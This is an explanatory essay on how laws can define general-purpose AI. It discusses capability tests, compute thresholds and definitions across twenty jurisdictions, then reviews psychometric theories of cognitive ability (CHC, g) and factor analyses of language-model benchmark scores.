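# Defining general-purpose AI in law: capability tests and levels of cognitive ability

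## What a legal definition of general-purpose AI has to do

General-purpose AI is a legal category for AI models that can do many different kinds of work. A single model may translate a letter, write software and answer questions about tax. The category dates from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which attaches special duties to such models. Legislators elsewhere have since written rules for all or some of these models. Such laws need a definition to establish which models they cover.

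A legal definition of general-purpose AI has to give a yes-or-no answer, although models vary by degree in how general they are and how good they are. Suppose a company submits a new model to a regulator. The model writes decent computer code, translates between four languages and summarises contracts, but it is useless with images. The regulator has to decide whether it counts as general-purpose under the statute. If it does, the developer may have to assess risks, run tests and report incidents, none of which the statute requires otherwise.

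### Covering too much and covering too little

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) explains that, in legal terms, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have covered. Both errors depend on the law's purpose, so a definition that suits a statute on faked videos may be useless in one on help with biological weapons.

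The EU ran into over-inclusion while drafting its definition. In 2022 its Council proposed wording based on "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, pattern detection and translation. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that this wording might cover even linear regression, a basic method of fitting a straight line to data. They also cite a survey of European start-ups in which 45 percent said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13 percent were unsure, which suggests that the definition covered more than its drafters intended.

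Under-inclusion is harder to notice, because those a definition leaves out have no reason to complain. Schuett points out that definitions requiring a system to achieve its goals exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car. Any law that identifies dangerous models by their competence similarly risks excluding models that are dangerous because they fail.

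He also requires a definition to be precise enough to give a clear answer, understandable at least in principle to non-experts, practicable on the information people usually have, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. A drafter will struggle to meet all four requirements. A numerical threshold is precise but may be out of date in a few years, while a phrase like "significant generality" lasts longer but leaves developers unsure what it covers. Under the EU principle of legal certainty, people must be able to know exactly what a rule requires of them.

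### Breadth and level

Much of the guessing comes from treating two properties as one. Breadth, or generality, is how many kinds of task a model can do, and level is how well it does each of them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate the two when they grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the range of a human mind.

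AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has a very high level of ability but the least possible breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on the scale of Morris and colleagues, where "Virtuoso" requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The general systems of about 2024 had far greater breadth but reached only "Emerging" on the same scale.

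Uuk and colleagues use a rudimentary autocomplete program as an example of the opposite case. In theory, it could finish a report on any subject by suggesting one word after another, so its range is enormous, but the report would be terrible.

A law could therefore cover AlphaGo if it has no requirement for breadth, or autocomplete if it has no requirement for level. The EU definition mentions both, in the words "generality" and "competently", but gives no figure for either. From here on, "capability" means what a model can do at a stated level of difficulty under stated conditions.

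Breadth is harder to quantify, because someone has to decide what counts as one task. A proposal that Uuk and colleagues discuss would have counted a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably carry out ten or so tasks from an official EU list. No such list existed, and the candidates vary widely in how finely they divide work. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and a coarser list of about 300 work activities. "Recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks on the long list. A model could therefore do ten tasks from that list without being general in any useful sense, but doing ten activities from the short list would be much better evidence of breadth. Psychologists who test people face the same difficulty and group narrow abilities under broader ones.

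### The model and the system around it

The regulator also has to know whether it is dealing with a model or a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure of the computations that use those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the system people used to interact with it.

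The line between a model and a system decides who bears a duty. Obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can fall on a company that merely built a product on someone else's model. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene materials. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the system had elicited the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and the service returned once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may by then have been part of the model itself, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it.

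A model and the product built on it can also differ in breadth. AI Dungeon was a single-purpose system, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3. Players found that they could use the rest of GPT-3's abilities with the right prompts. A definition based solely on the product's stated purpose would have classified it as a game.

### Four kinds of rule

A statute has roughly four ways to say which models it covers, and it can combine them.

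The oldest kind of definition is a description in words. Such a description can stay usable for a long time. When Schuett compared existing definitions of AI, some of them decades old, with his requirements, flexibility was the only one they clearly met. But descriptions are vague, so two honest readers can disagree about whether the same phrase applies to the same model. Schuett recommended naming the sources of risk, such as a technical approach, an application or a particular capability, instead of defining "AI" for this purpose.

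A proxy is an easily measured quantity that a law uses in place of the property it is meant to regulate. For advanced models, the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, it is the most common way for laws to define "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. A compute threshold can single out a few large models and spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. But compute is only loosely tied to harm, and better algorithms can reduce the compute a capable model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a measure of risk.

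A capability test scores a model on a set of tasks. It comes closer than any other rule to measuring what lawmakers care about. But somebody has to choose the tests and the pass mark, and developers who want their models to fall outside the law have a reason to misrepresent what those models can do. One proposal made during the EU negotiations, which Uuk and colleagues reproduce, would have covered any system scoring above "x%" on a standard EU test suite for generality, but it left the value of x undecided, and choosing that value is most of the problem.

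The remaining option is a comparison with human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, for instance, use the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. The strength of this kind of rule is that everyone has some idea of what it means, but the drafter still has to specify which people, which tasks, and whether the model must match them at all of those tasks or only at most. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody can assess this, because the set of tasks to check keeps growing. In practice, a human comparison often becomes the pass mark of a capability test, which adds the difficulties of testing.

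### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A battery is a set of tests chosen to cover several abilities. Developers usually evaluate language models on batteries of benchmarks, which may include exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, and programming problems.

A threshold is the value at or above which a legal rule applies. A law that uses a battery of tests can set several. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use, and a system reaches a given level only if it meets all of them. Its score for a family is its worst result on any battery in that family. If the results were combined into a single average instead, excellent programming could make up for a missing memory. The choice between separate thresholds and an average can decide whether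 a law covers a model, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts and memory. Testing a model requires a program to supply the questions and collect the answers, and that program may also provide a calculator or allow a second try. Every score therefore measures a small system, the model and harness together, even when a regulator wants to classify only the model.

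Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its designers claim it measures. A written driving exam has good construct validity for knowledge of the traffic rules but very little for the ability to park. The best-known complaint of this sort about AI comes from the researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill and not intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts.

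How much it matters where a model's skill came from depends on the law's purpose. If legislators fear that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the skill is dangerous however the model acquired it. If they want to identify general models, the source of the skill matters a great deal, because a high score on the listed tasks may reveal little about how the model would do on other tasks.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

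Few legislatures have faced these difficulties yet. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, read the statutes, bills, official guidance and national strategies of places that host no developer of frontier models, which excludes the United States and China. They chose these places for their spread and warn against generalising from them. The sample covers texts published up to 30 July 2026 in the European Union, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

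A study of 101 legal and policy texts from twenty jurisdictions found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class of it. Seventeen of the jurisdictions had at least one definition, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Of the 101 texts, 59 (58 percent) apply provisions to this class of AI without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding instruments contain a definition, compared with nearly half of the guidance, strategies and other non-binding texts.

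The most popular term is not "general-purpose AI" at all.

| Defined term | Definitions that use it |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | 27 |
| Large language model | 13 |
| General-purpose AI | 8 |
| Foundation model | 6 |

(One definition can use several terms, so the figures do not add up to 52.)

Most of the definitions describe AI by the content it produces, such as text or images, which is also how generative AI is defined. Just over two thirds do not mention the capacity to perform a variety of tasks, which distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI. This is partly because Schwab and colleagues included definitions of generative AI in their collection, and eighteen of these name none of the features the study uses to identify general-purpose AI. Without those eighteen, the share that does not mention variety of tasks falls to about half of the remaining thirty-four.

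The definitions also blur the line between model and system. Half describe a model, only four describe a system in the EU's sense, and eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions rely on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold, which both base on training compute.

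Singapore's framework for generative AI defines the technology only by its output, so it covers a small tool that generates pictures but not a highly general model that generates no content.

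## Levels between narrow skill and general intelligence in psychometrics

To judge how general a model is, a regulator has to know which tasks draw on the same ability. Psychologists have worked on that problem for humans since 1904. In the field of psychometrics, they measure mental abilities by giving many tests to many people and studying the pattern of the scores. They have developed several hierarchies that place "broad" abilities between single skills and general intelligence. The best known is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which some proposals for AI borrow.

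In these hierarchies, an ability's level refers to the range of tests it affects, not to how well anyone performs.

### Tests that rise and fall together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at picturing how a folded sheet of paper will look once opened. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the British psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to note it. The pattern can be strong. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* gives correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between the mathematics, verbal, science and problem-solving scores in PISA, the OECD's tests of school pupils. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other,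 and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other exactly.

Factor analysis is a technique for explaining a table of correlations by a smaller number of unobserved quantities, or factors. Suppose that a thousand people take two verbal tests and two spatial tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Paper folding | Block rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
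| General knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paper folding | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Block rotation | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 1 |

A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are linked. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, would give a correlation of 0.45.

A single factor cannot produce this table. The two verbal tests have the same correlations with the spatial tests, so their loadings would have to be equal, and their correlation of 0.64 with each other would require loadings of 0.8. The two spatial tests would also have loadings of 0.8, for the same reason. Vocabulary and paper folding would then correlate at 0.64 too, but in the table they correlate at only 0.31.

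Two factors do better. If the verbal tests load 0.8 on a verbal factor and the spatial tests load 0.8 on a spatial factor, both correlations of 0.64 come out right. To explain the remaining 0.31, the two factors must themselves correlate at 0.49, because 0.8 × 0.49 × 0.8 is about 0.31. The analyst can then repeat the procedure one level up and look for a factor that explains this 0.49. A higher factor on which the verbal and spatial factors both load 0.7 would do it, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That higher factor is g, the general factor, a statistical summary of the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise together. (Other pairs of loadings also multiply to 0.49, so a real study needs at least three broad factors to settle the figures.)

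Researchers choose the factors' names, because the calculation does not supply them. They look at which tests load on a factor and decide that a word such as "spatial" fairly describes what those tests have in common.

### From two factors to three strata

Spearman's theory had only two levels. Each test score depended on a general factor, g, and on something specific to that test. He worked mainly with tasks resembling schoolwork, and g explained the correlations between them quite well. His theory implies that vocabulary and general knowledge have nothing in common except g, which does not fit the invented table.

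In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students and found seven factors, which he called primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He placed all seven on one level. His choice of sample may have helped to hide g. College students have already passed a selection process, so they probably differ less in general ability than the whole population, and smaller differences produce weaker correlations between tests.

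Later researchers showed that Spearman and Thurstone could both be right, because a test score can depend on a general factor (g), a group factor and a specific factor at the same time. Researchers model this in two main ways. In a hierarchical model, g affects the group factors, which in turn affect test scores. In a bifactor model, g and a group factor each affect a test score directly.

Philip Vernon's 1950 hierarchy had three levels, with the general factor, g, at the top. The second level had two major group factors, one covering verbal, numerical and educational abilities and the other covering practical, mechanical, spatial and physical abilities. The third level had minor group factors such as number, mechanical information and manual ability.

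Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn divided the intermediate level differently, into fluid ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is the knowledge and skill that people acquire from their culture. The two correlate highly, perhaps because students use reasoning to build their verbal knowledge, but fluid ability peaks earlier and then declines in a way that crystallised ability does not. The theory eventually had two levels, with about 80 primary abilities grouped under eight broad ones, and no general factor (g).

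In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets from almost a century of research, using a similar statistical procedure throughout. He then had to decide when factors from different studies were the same ability, and Kyllonen describes these decisions as informed but subjective. Carroll arrived at three levels, which he called strata, with general intelligence at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle, and 4 to 14 narrow abilities under each broad ability. For instance, the broad ability of fluid intelligence covered induction, general sequential reasoning, quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning.

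According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Horn and Carroll took different approaches but found essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities at the middle level. This is some of the better evidence that the middle level is not just one researcher's way of sorting tests, although both men relied on factor analysis and partly on the same kinds of test.

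### CHC theory and its broad abilities

CHC theory combines the work of Cattell, Horn and Carroll. It has three levels: narrow abilities, broad abilities, and g. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that Richard Woodcock, co-author of the Woodcock-Johnson test batteries, negotiated the name with Horn and Carroll in 1999, when two overlapping test projects needed a common vocabulary. The three theorists never published a joint statement, and both Horn and Carroll were annoyed when readers took the name as proof that they agreed. McGrew, who worked with both for many years, recommends the plural "CHC theories".

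A common version has about ten broad abilities. Most of the example tasks below come from the Woodcock-Johnson batteries.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems where earlier learning is little help | Work out the rule behind a set of geometric figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge, or crystallised ability (Gc) | Knowing the language and facts of one's culture and using them | Name the object in a picture |
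| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematics that a person has learned | Do a written calculation |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Skill with written language | Spell a word |
| Short-term or working memory (Gsm or Gwm) | Holding information in mind for a few seconds and working on it | Repeat a series of numbers backwards |
| Long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) | Storing information and recalling it fluently later | Learn the names of cartoon characters and recall them |
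| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving shapes and changing them in the mind | Find the same block pattern after someone has turned it |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and combining them | Hear separate syllables and say the whole word |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy mental tasks quickly | Circle the matching pair in each row of numbers within three minutes |
| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding quickly to a single signal | Press a button when a light comes on |

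Narrow abilities are much more specific. Those under visual processing include spatial scanning, which people use to find a path through a maze, and visual memory, which they use to recognise a picture they saw earlier. A person can be good at mazes and poor at remembering pictures, although people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

Accounts differ on the number of broad and narrow abilities. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* gives about ten broad and more than 70 narrow abilities, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* gives nine and over 100. A recent version has 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, including one for touch. According to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, many researchers now also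 split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, learning efficiently and retrieving fluently.

CHC theory's list of broad abilities does not give every important mental function its own entry. For example, *How do we measure attention?* points out that the theory has no broad ability for attention and instead mentions it under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed.

Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed a different hierarchy in 2005, the g-VPR model, which has four levels. Many narrow primary abilities are at the bottom, with about nine somewhat broader ones above them. Verbal ability, perceptual ability and the mental rotation of images form the third level, and g is at the top. They started from Vernon's division, which fitted their data better than the fluid-crystallised model or Carroll's, but still not very well. They added a memory factor, then made image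 rotation a separate factor to remove contradictions in the loadings.

Their final model fitted better than its rivals. Kyllonen doubts that a slightly better fit on a few datasets justifies replacing CHC theory. Johnson later conceded that her model was no closer than Carroll's to the mind's natural divisions. Her reasons were that factor analysis returns only what researchers put into it and that no task measures only one ability.

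Carroll's work shows that the factors an analysis finds depend heavily on which tests it includes. When he analysed 29 tests from one Woodcock-Johnson battery, he found a weak "language" factor that he thought needed more study. A later analysis of 46 tests, which included more tests of spelling, reading and writing, found a clear reading and writing factor. McGrew concludes that the weak factor probably reflected the same ability, measured with too few tests.

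### What one test reveals about the levels above it

A hierarchical model allows a calculation of how much a single test reveals about g. The vocabulary test in the invented table loads 0.8 on verbal ability, and verbal ability loads 0.7 on g. The test's link with g is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a loading gives a share of the variance, the statistician's measure of how widely people's scores spread. The variance of the test then divides into three parts:

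- g accounts for 0.56², or about 31 percent.
- Verbal ability accounts for 0.8², or 64 percent, in total. Subtracting the 31 percent that comes from g leaves about 33 percent from verbal ability alone.
- The remaining 36 percent comes from neither. It reflects narrower skills, features peculiar to this test, and measurement error.

More than two thirds of the differences in vocabulary scores are therefore unrelated to g. If a woman scores two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2 percent, the best estimate of her g is only 1.12 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, there is a 95 percent chance that her g lies between 0.5 standard deviations below average and 2.7 above, so she could have a very good vocabulary and slightly below-average general ability.

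Adding more tests of the same kind improves an estimate of g only a little, while adding different kinds of test improves it much more. With the same loadings throughout, g accounts for 43 percent of the variance in the average of four verbal tests. Even an unlimited number of verbal tests could not raise this share above 49 percent, because a perfect measure of verbal ability would still load only 0.7 on g. The share is 65 percent for four tests from four different broad abilities, and 80 percent for nine tests from nine broad abilities.

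Inferring a narrow skill from general intelligence (g) is just as uncertain as inferring g from a narrow skill. A person with high g will probably be better than average at rotating blocks, but many such people are not.

Real tests vary a good deal around these invented figures. Kyllonen says g explains 30 to 70 percent of the variance in a test score. In the 46-test analysis that McGrew reports, loadings on g ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, so g explained between about 6 and 74 percent of the variance, depending on the test.

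### The argument over g

Horn accepted that the broad abilities correlate, but he denied that anything in the brain corresponds to g, which he considered a statistical abstraction from these correlations. If he was right, a hierarchy of human abilities should end at the broad level, and a person's overall score is a convenient average of several different abilities.

Carroll thought that g might reflect a biological property that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information. Shortly before his death in 2003, he published analyses of two sets of tests and found a large general factor in both. He argued that the two factors were hard to tell apart, even though the broad abilities beneath them were not identical. He thought the results tended to discredit Horn's model.

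McGrew and Carroll spent a week that year working on the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on the 46 tests, and McGrew completed the planned second stage of the analysis in 2022. He found that 35 of the tests had a loading of at least 0.5 on g, which he takes as support for Carroll over Horn. The result shows that a model with a strong general factor describes the scores well, but a good statistical fit cannot settle Horn's objection, which concerned what such a factor represents. Carroll admitted as much when he wrote that g might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew himself distinguishes "psychometric g", the factor calculated from the scores, from "theoretical g", the still unidentified brain mechanism that is supposed to produce it.

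Cattell took a position between the two. He replaced the single g with several general capacities used in almost every mental task, including fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval fluency and speed. He thought crystallised ability was broad enough to behave like another general capacity.

Researchers also dispute whether g is the same thing as fluid reasoning. The Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson found the two hard to distinguish, and Kyllonen describes them as identical or nearly so. The 46-test data do not support this. Fluid reasoning had a high loading on g (0.83), but crystallised ability (0.89) and reading and writing (0.88) had higher ones. The battery included many tests of school knowledge, which may have pulled the general factor towards learned material.

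### Criticism of CHC theory

In 2019 the journal *Applied Measurement in Education* published a special issue on CHC theory, with critical articles by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, by John Wasserman, and several others. According to Kyllonen's summary, the critics object that CHC theory contains too many abilities, some with too little evidence, and that it emphasises the broad abilities although g often explains more of the variance in scores. They also say researchers should replicate the results with tests other than the Woodcock-Johnson.

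The second objection matters in schools, where psychologists use CHC theory to diagnose learning difficulties. A psychologist may report that a child is weak in processing speed but strong in visual processing. If most of the variance in both scores comes from g, little is left to distinguish the two abilities, and some of that is measurement error, so the difference between the child's scores may mean very little. Critics add that researchers have not shown that such profiles help to identify or teach children with specific learning disorders.

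Other criticisms concern where CHC theory places particular abilities. The theory classifies quantitative reasoning as a narrow ability under fluid reasoning, but Wasserman argued that mathematical ability may belong at a higher level because mathematical prodigies exist. Critics also objected that the long-term retrieval factor combined recalling known facts with producing new ideas, which is closer to creativity. The later division of that factor partly answers this objection.

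The critics also called the evidence circular, because test developers had used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson batteries and researchers then used scores from those batteries to confirm it. McGrew accepts that the criticism was fair in the early years but considers it out of date. The best evidence for his reply is *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020), which analysed six intelligence tests together, using data from nearly 4,000 people aged 6 to 18. By McGrew's account, the results supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 individual tests.

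That answers the worry about dependence on a single battery fairly well. It answers the charge of circularity less completely, because CHC theory has guided the design of most major intelligence tests, so the six tests are not fully independent of it. It does not address the practical objection, because a classification can be correct even if a child's score on one of its categories adds little to what the psychologist already knows from the overall score.

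### Correlations without a general factor

Tests can correlate positively without a general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916 with what psychologists now call a sampling model. If a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250. If a person's score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds a test uses, the two tests will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. Every pair of tests will correlate positively, and factor analysis will find a strong g, although no single bond has a general influence.

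According to process overlap theory, a modern theory related to this idea, tests correlate because they require overlapping sets of mental processes. Some of these processes, particularly those that control attention and working memory, are needed for a very wide range of tests. This fits the finding that working memory correlates closely with fluid reasoning. On this account, g summarises the overlap but does not cause it.

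Another alternative, dynamic mutualism, proposes that abilities start out largely independent and then strengthen one another as a child develops. A child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, learns more facts from books, and so has more to reason with. After years of this, children who are ahead in one ability are usually ahead in others. If the theory is right, training one ability might also improve related ones. Early reports that working-memory exercises improve fluid reasoning did not hold up under later scrutiny. This is some evidence against the theory, though a course of exercises is very short compared with a childhood.

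Psychometric network analysis suits these accounts. It represents tests as points and links two of them only if they still correlate after controlling for all the others. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Woodcock-Johnson scores from people aged 9 to 19. Such a network contains no g. McGrew nevertheless uses networks alongside factor analysis, because the links may suggest which abilities help children learn reading and mathematics.

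All these accounts predict that test scores will correlate positively, so a table of correlations cannot show which is right. Carroll sensibly inferred from a lack of correlation between two abilities that the processes behind them are probably different, but he was much more cautious about inferring from a correlation that the processes are the same.

### Gardner's and Sternberg's lists

Two well-known theories aim to describe intelligence more broadly than conventional tests do. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, published in 1983, has no g and puts seven separate intelligences on a single level: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. Gardner compiled his list without using correlations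 between test scores, looking instead for abilities that brain damage can destroy or spare separately, that prodigies show in isolation, and that different cultures value.

Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. He argues that conventional tests concentrate on the analytical part and neglect the practical knowledge that people pick up without being taught.

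Critics usually object that Gardner's intelligences are not as separate as he claims, because scores on verbal, mathematical and spatial tests correlate. His defenders can reply that written tests all require language and logic, so some of the correlation may come from the test format. That reply is reasonable for music or for understanding other people, but weaker for spatial and verbal ability, where the correlations appear across many kinds of task.

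The hierarchies also now include some of the abilities that Gardner and Sternberg wanted to add. Carroll placed musical discrimination under auditory perception and originality under broad retrieval ability. CHC theory has a category for bodily movement. On understanding others, Kyllonen cites a 2014 study in which Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave people tests of emotional intelligence together with CHC-type tests and found that emotional intelligence formed a broad factor of its own. Practical intelligence is harder to place because much of it is knowledge about a particular job or setting.

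### Levels that describe differences between people

Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. It would find no g in a group of people with identical abilities, even if they were all brilliant. For the same reason, the 31 percent in the vocabulary example is a share of the differences within a particular group, not a share of any one person's answers. The figure would be different in a group with a wider or narrower spread of ability.

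The three levels of CHC theory all apply to a person at the same time, so they are not stages of development either. A six-year-old who takes a full battery of tests gets scores for narrow, broad and overall ability. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, by contrast, described stages that children pass through in order, and a child at a later stage can solve problems that younger children cannot. Some versions of CHC theory include Piaget's tasks as one narrow ability under fluid reasoning.

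The levels of the hierarchy describe how broad an ability is, not how strong it is. An exceptional ability to rotate shapes in the mind is still a narrow ability, and a person with very low general ability still has a position on g. When a person's fluid reasoning declines with age and their knowledge does not, their profile of scores changes, but the hierarchy keeps the same three levels.

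## Whether AI test scores fall into the same levels

CHC theory summarises how people differ in cognitive ability, and AI models may not differ in the same way. A law could still use the theory's categories, for example by covering any model that reaches a set score in "fluid reasoning" and "quantitative knowledge", each measured by a few tests. Such a rule makes sense only if a model that does well on the chosen tests of fluid reasoning would also do well on other tests of it.

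Since 2023, researchers have looked for this kind of pattern in language models, the AI models that work with text, by treating each model like a person taking a battery of tests. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others, and this tendency is stronger than it is among people. But researchers have not found CHC theory's broad abilities beneath that common factor.

### What a legal tier would need

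Scores on different abilities have to correlate across models. If a model's rank in arithmetic did not help predict its rank in anything else, every ability would need its own test.

Test scores also have to form groups, as people's scores on verbal and spatial tests do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies this to mathematics benchmarks. If scores on these benchmarks correlate no more closely with one another than with scores on a geography or history quiz, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability, even if the models plainly solve mathematical problems.

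A law that uses people as its yardstick also needs measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same property in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for comparing two populations. In the usual formula, a score has three parts:

score = starting level + (loading × ability) + noise

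Under strong invariance, the formula has the same values for people and for models. Weaker forms require only equal loadings.

Suppose that a reasoning test gives people 20 points plus 10 for each unit of reasoning ability, so a person who scores 70 has five units. Models may have seen many similar questions in training, and the same test might give them 65 points plus 2.5 per unit. A model that scores 70 would then have only two units. (The figures are invented.)

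### What the factor analyses found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues published the first factor analysis of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors together explained 82 percent of the variance. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method that copes better with small samples produced similar factors.

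Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested CHC theory more directly. They chose twelve tests to represent four of its abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The four-ability model failed because two of the abilities came out with negative variance of their own, which is impossible. A model with one general factor and one combined factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably.

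The problem may be that Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with one of the reading tests, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning, which both involved mathematics. HellaSwag also grouped with comprehension tasks in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues. It may never have been a good test of fluid reasoning, but a regulator would have to make the same sort of judgement and could easily make the same mistake.

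Also in 2024, according to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 77 models. This method is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. Kearns later analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks and found a single factor with high loadings on all ten. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of its core benchmarks.

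| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
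| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

These percentages are not fully comparable. Principal component analysis does not separate the variance that tests share from the variance caused by each test's own peculiarities and errors, while Kearns's 72 percent is a share of only the variance that the tests have in common. The 33 percent looks low because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which makes the factors easier to name but spreads the variance among them. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, which implies that a single unrotated component would explain at least 58 percent of the variance.

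In people, the general factor typically explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor is stronger in models partly because the tests are long and models do not get tired, so the scores contain little measurement error. When they used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people. Their twelve tests were also rather uniform, with none testing spatial ability and nine taken from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

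*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the general factor from its five benchmarks and examined the remaining correlations. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school mathematics with computer programming (0.53). A psychologist would not expect these groupings, and a legal tier called "mathematics" would instead put the two mathematics benchmarks together. The paper covered only 19 models, however, so the pairings may well change as new models appear.

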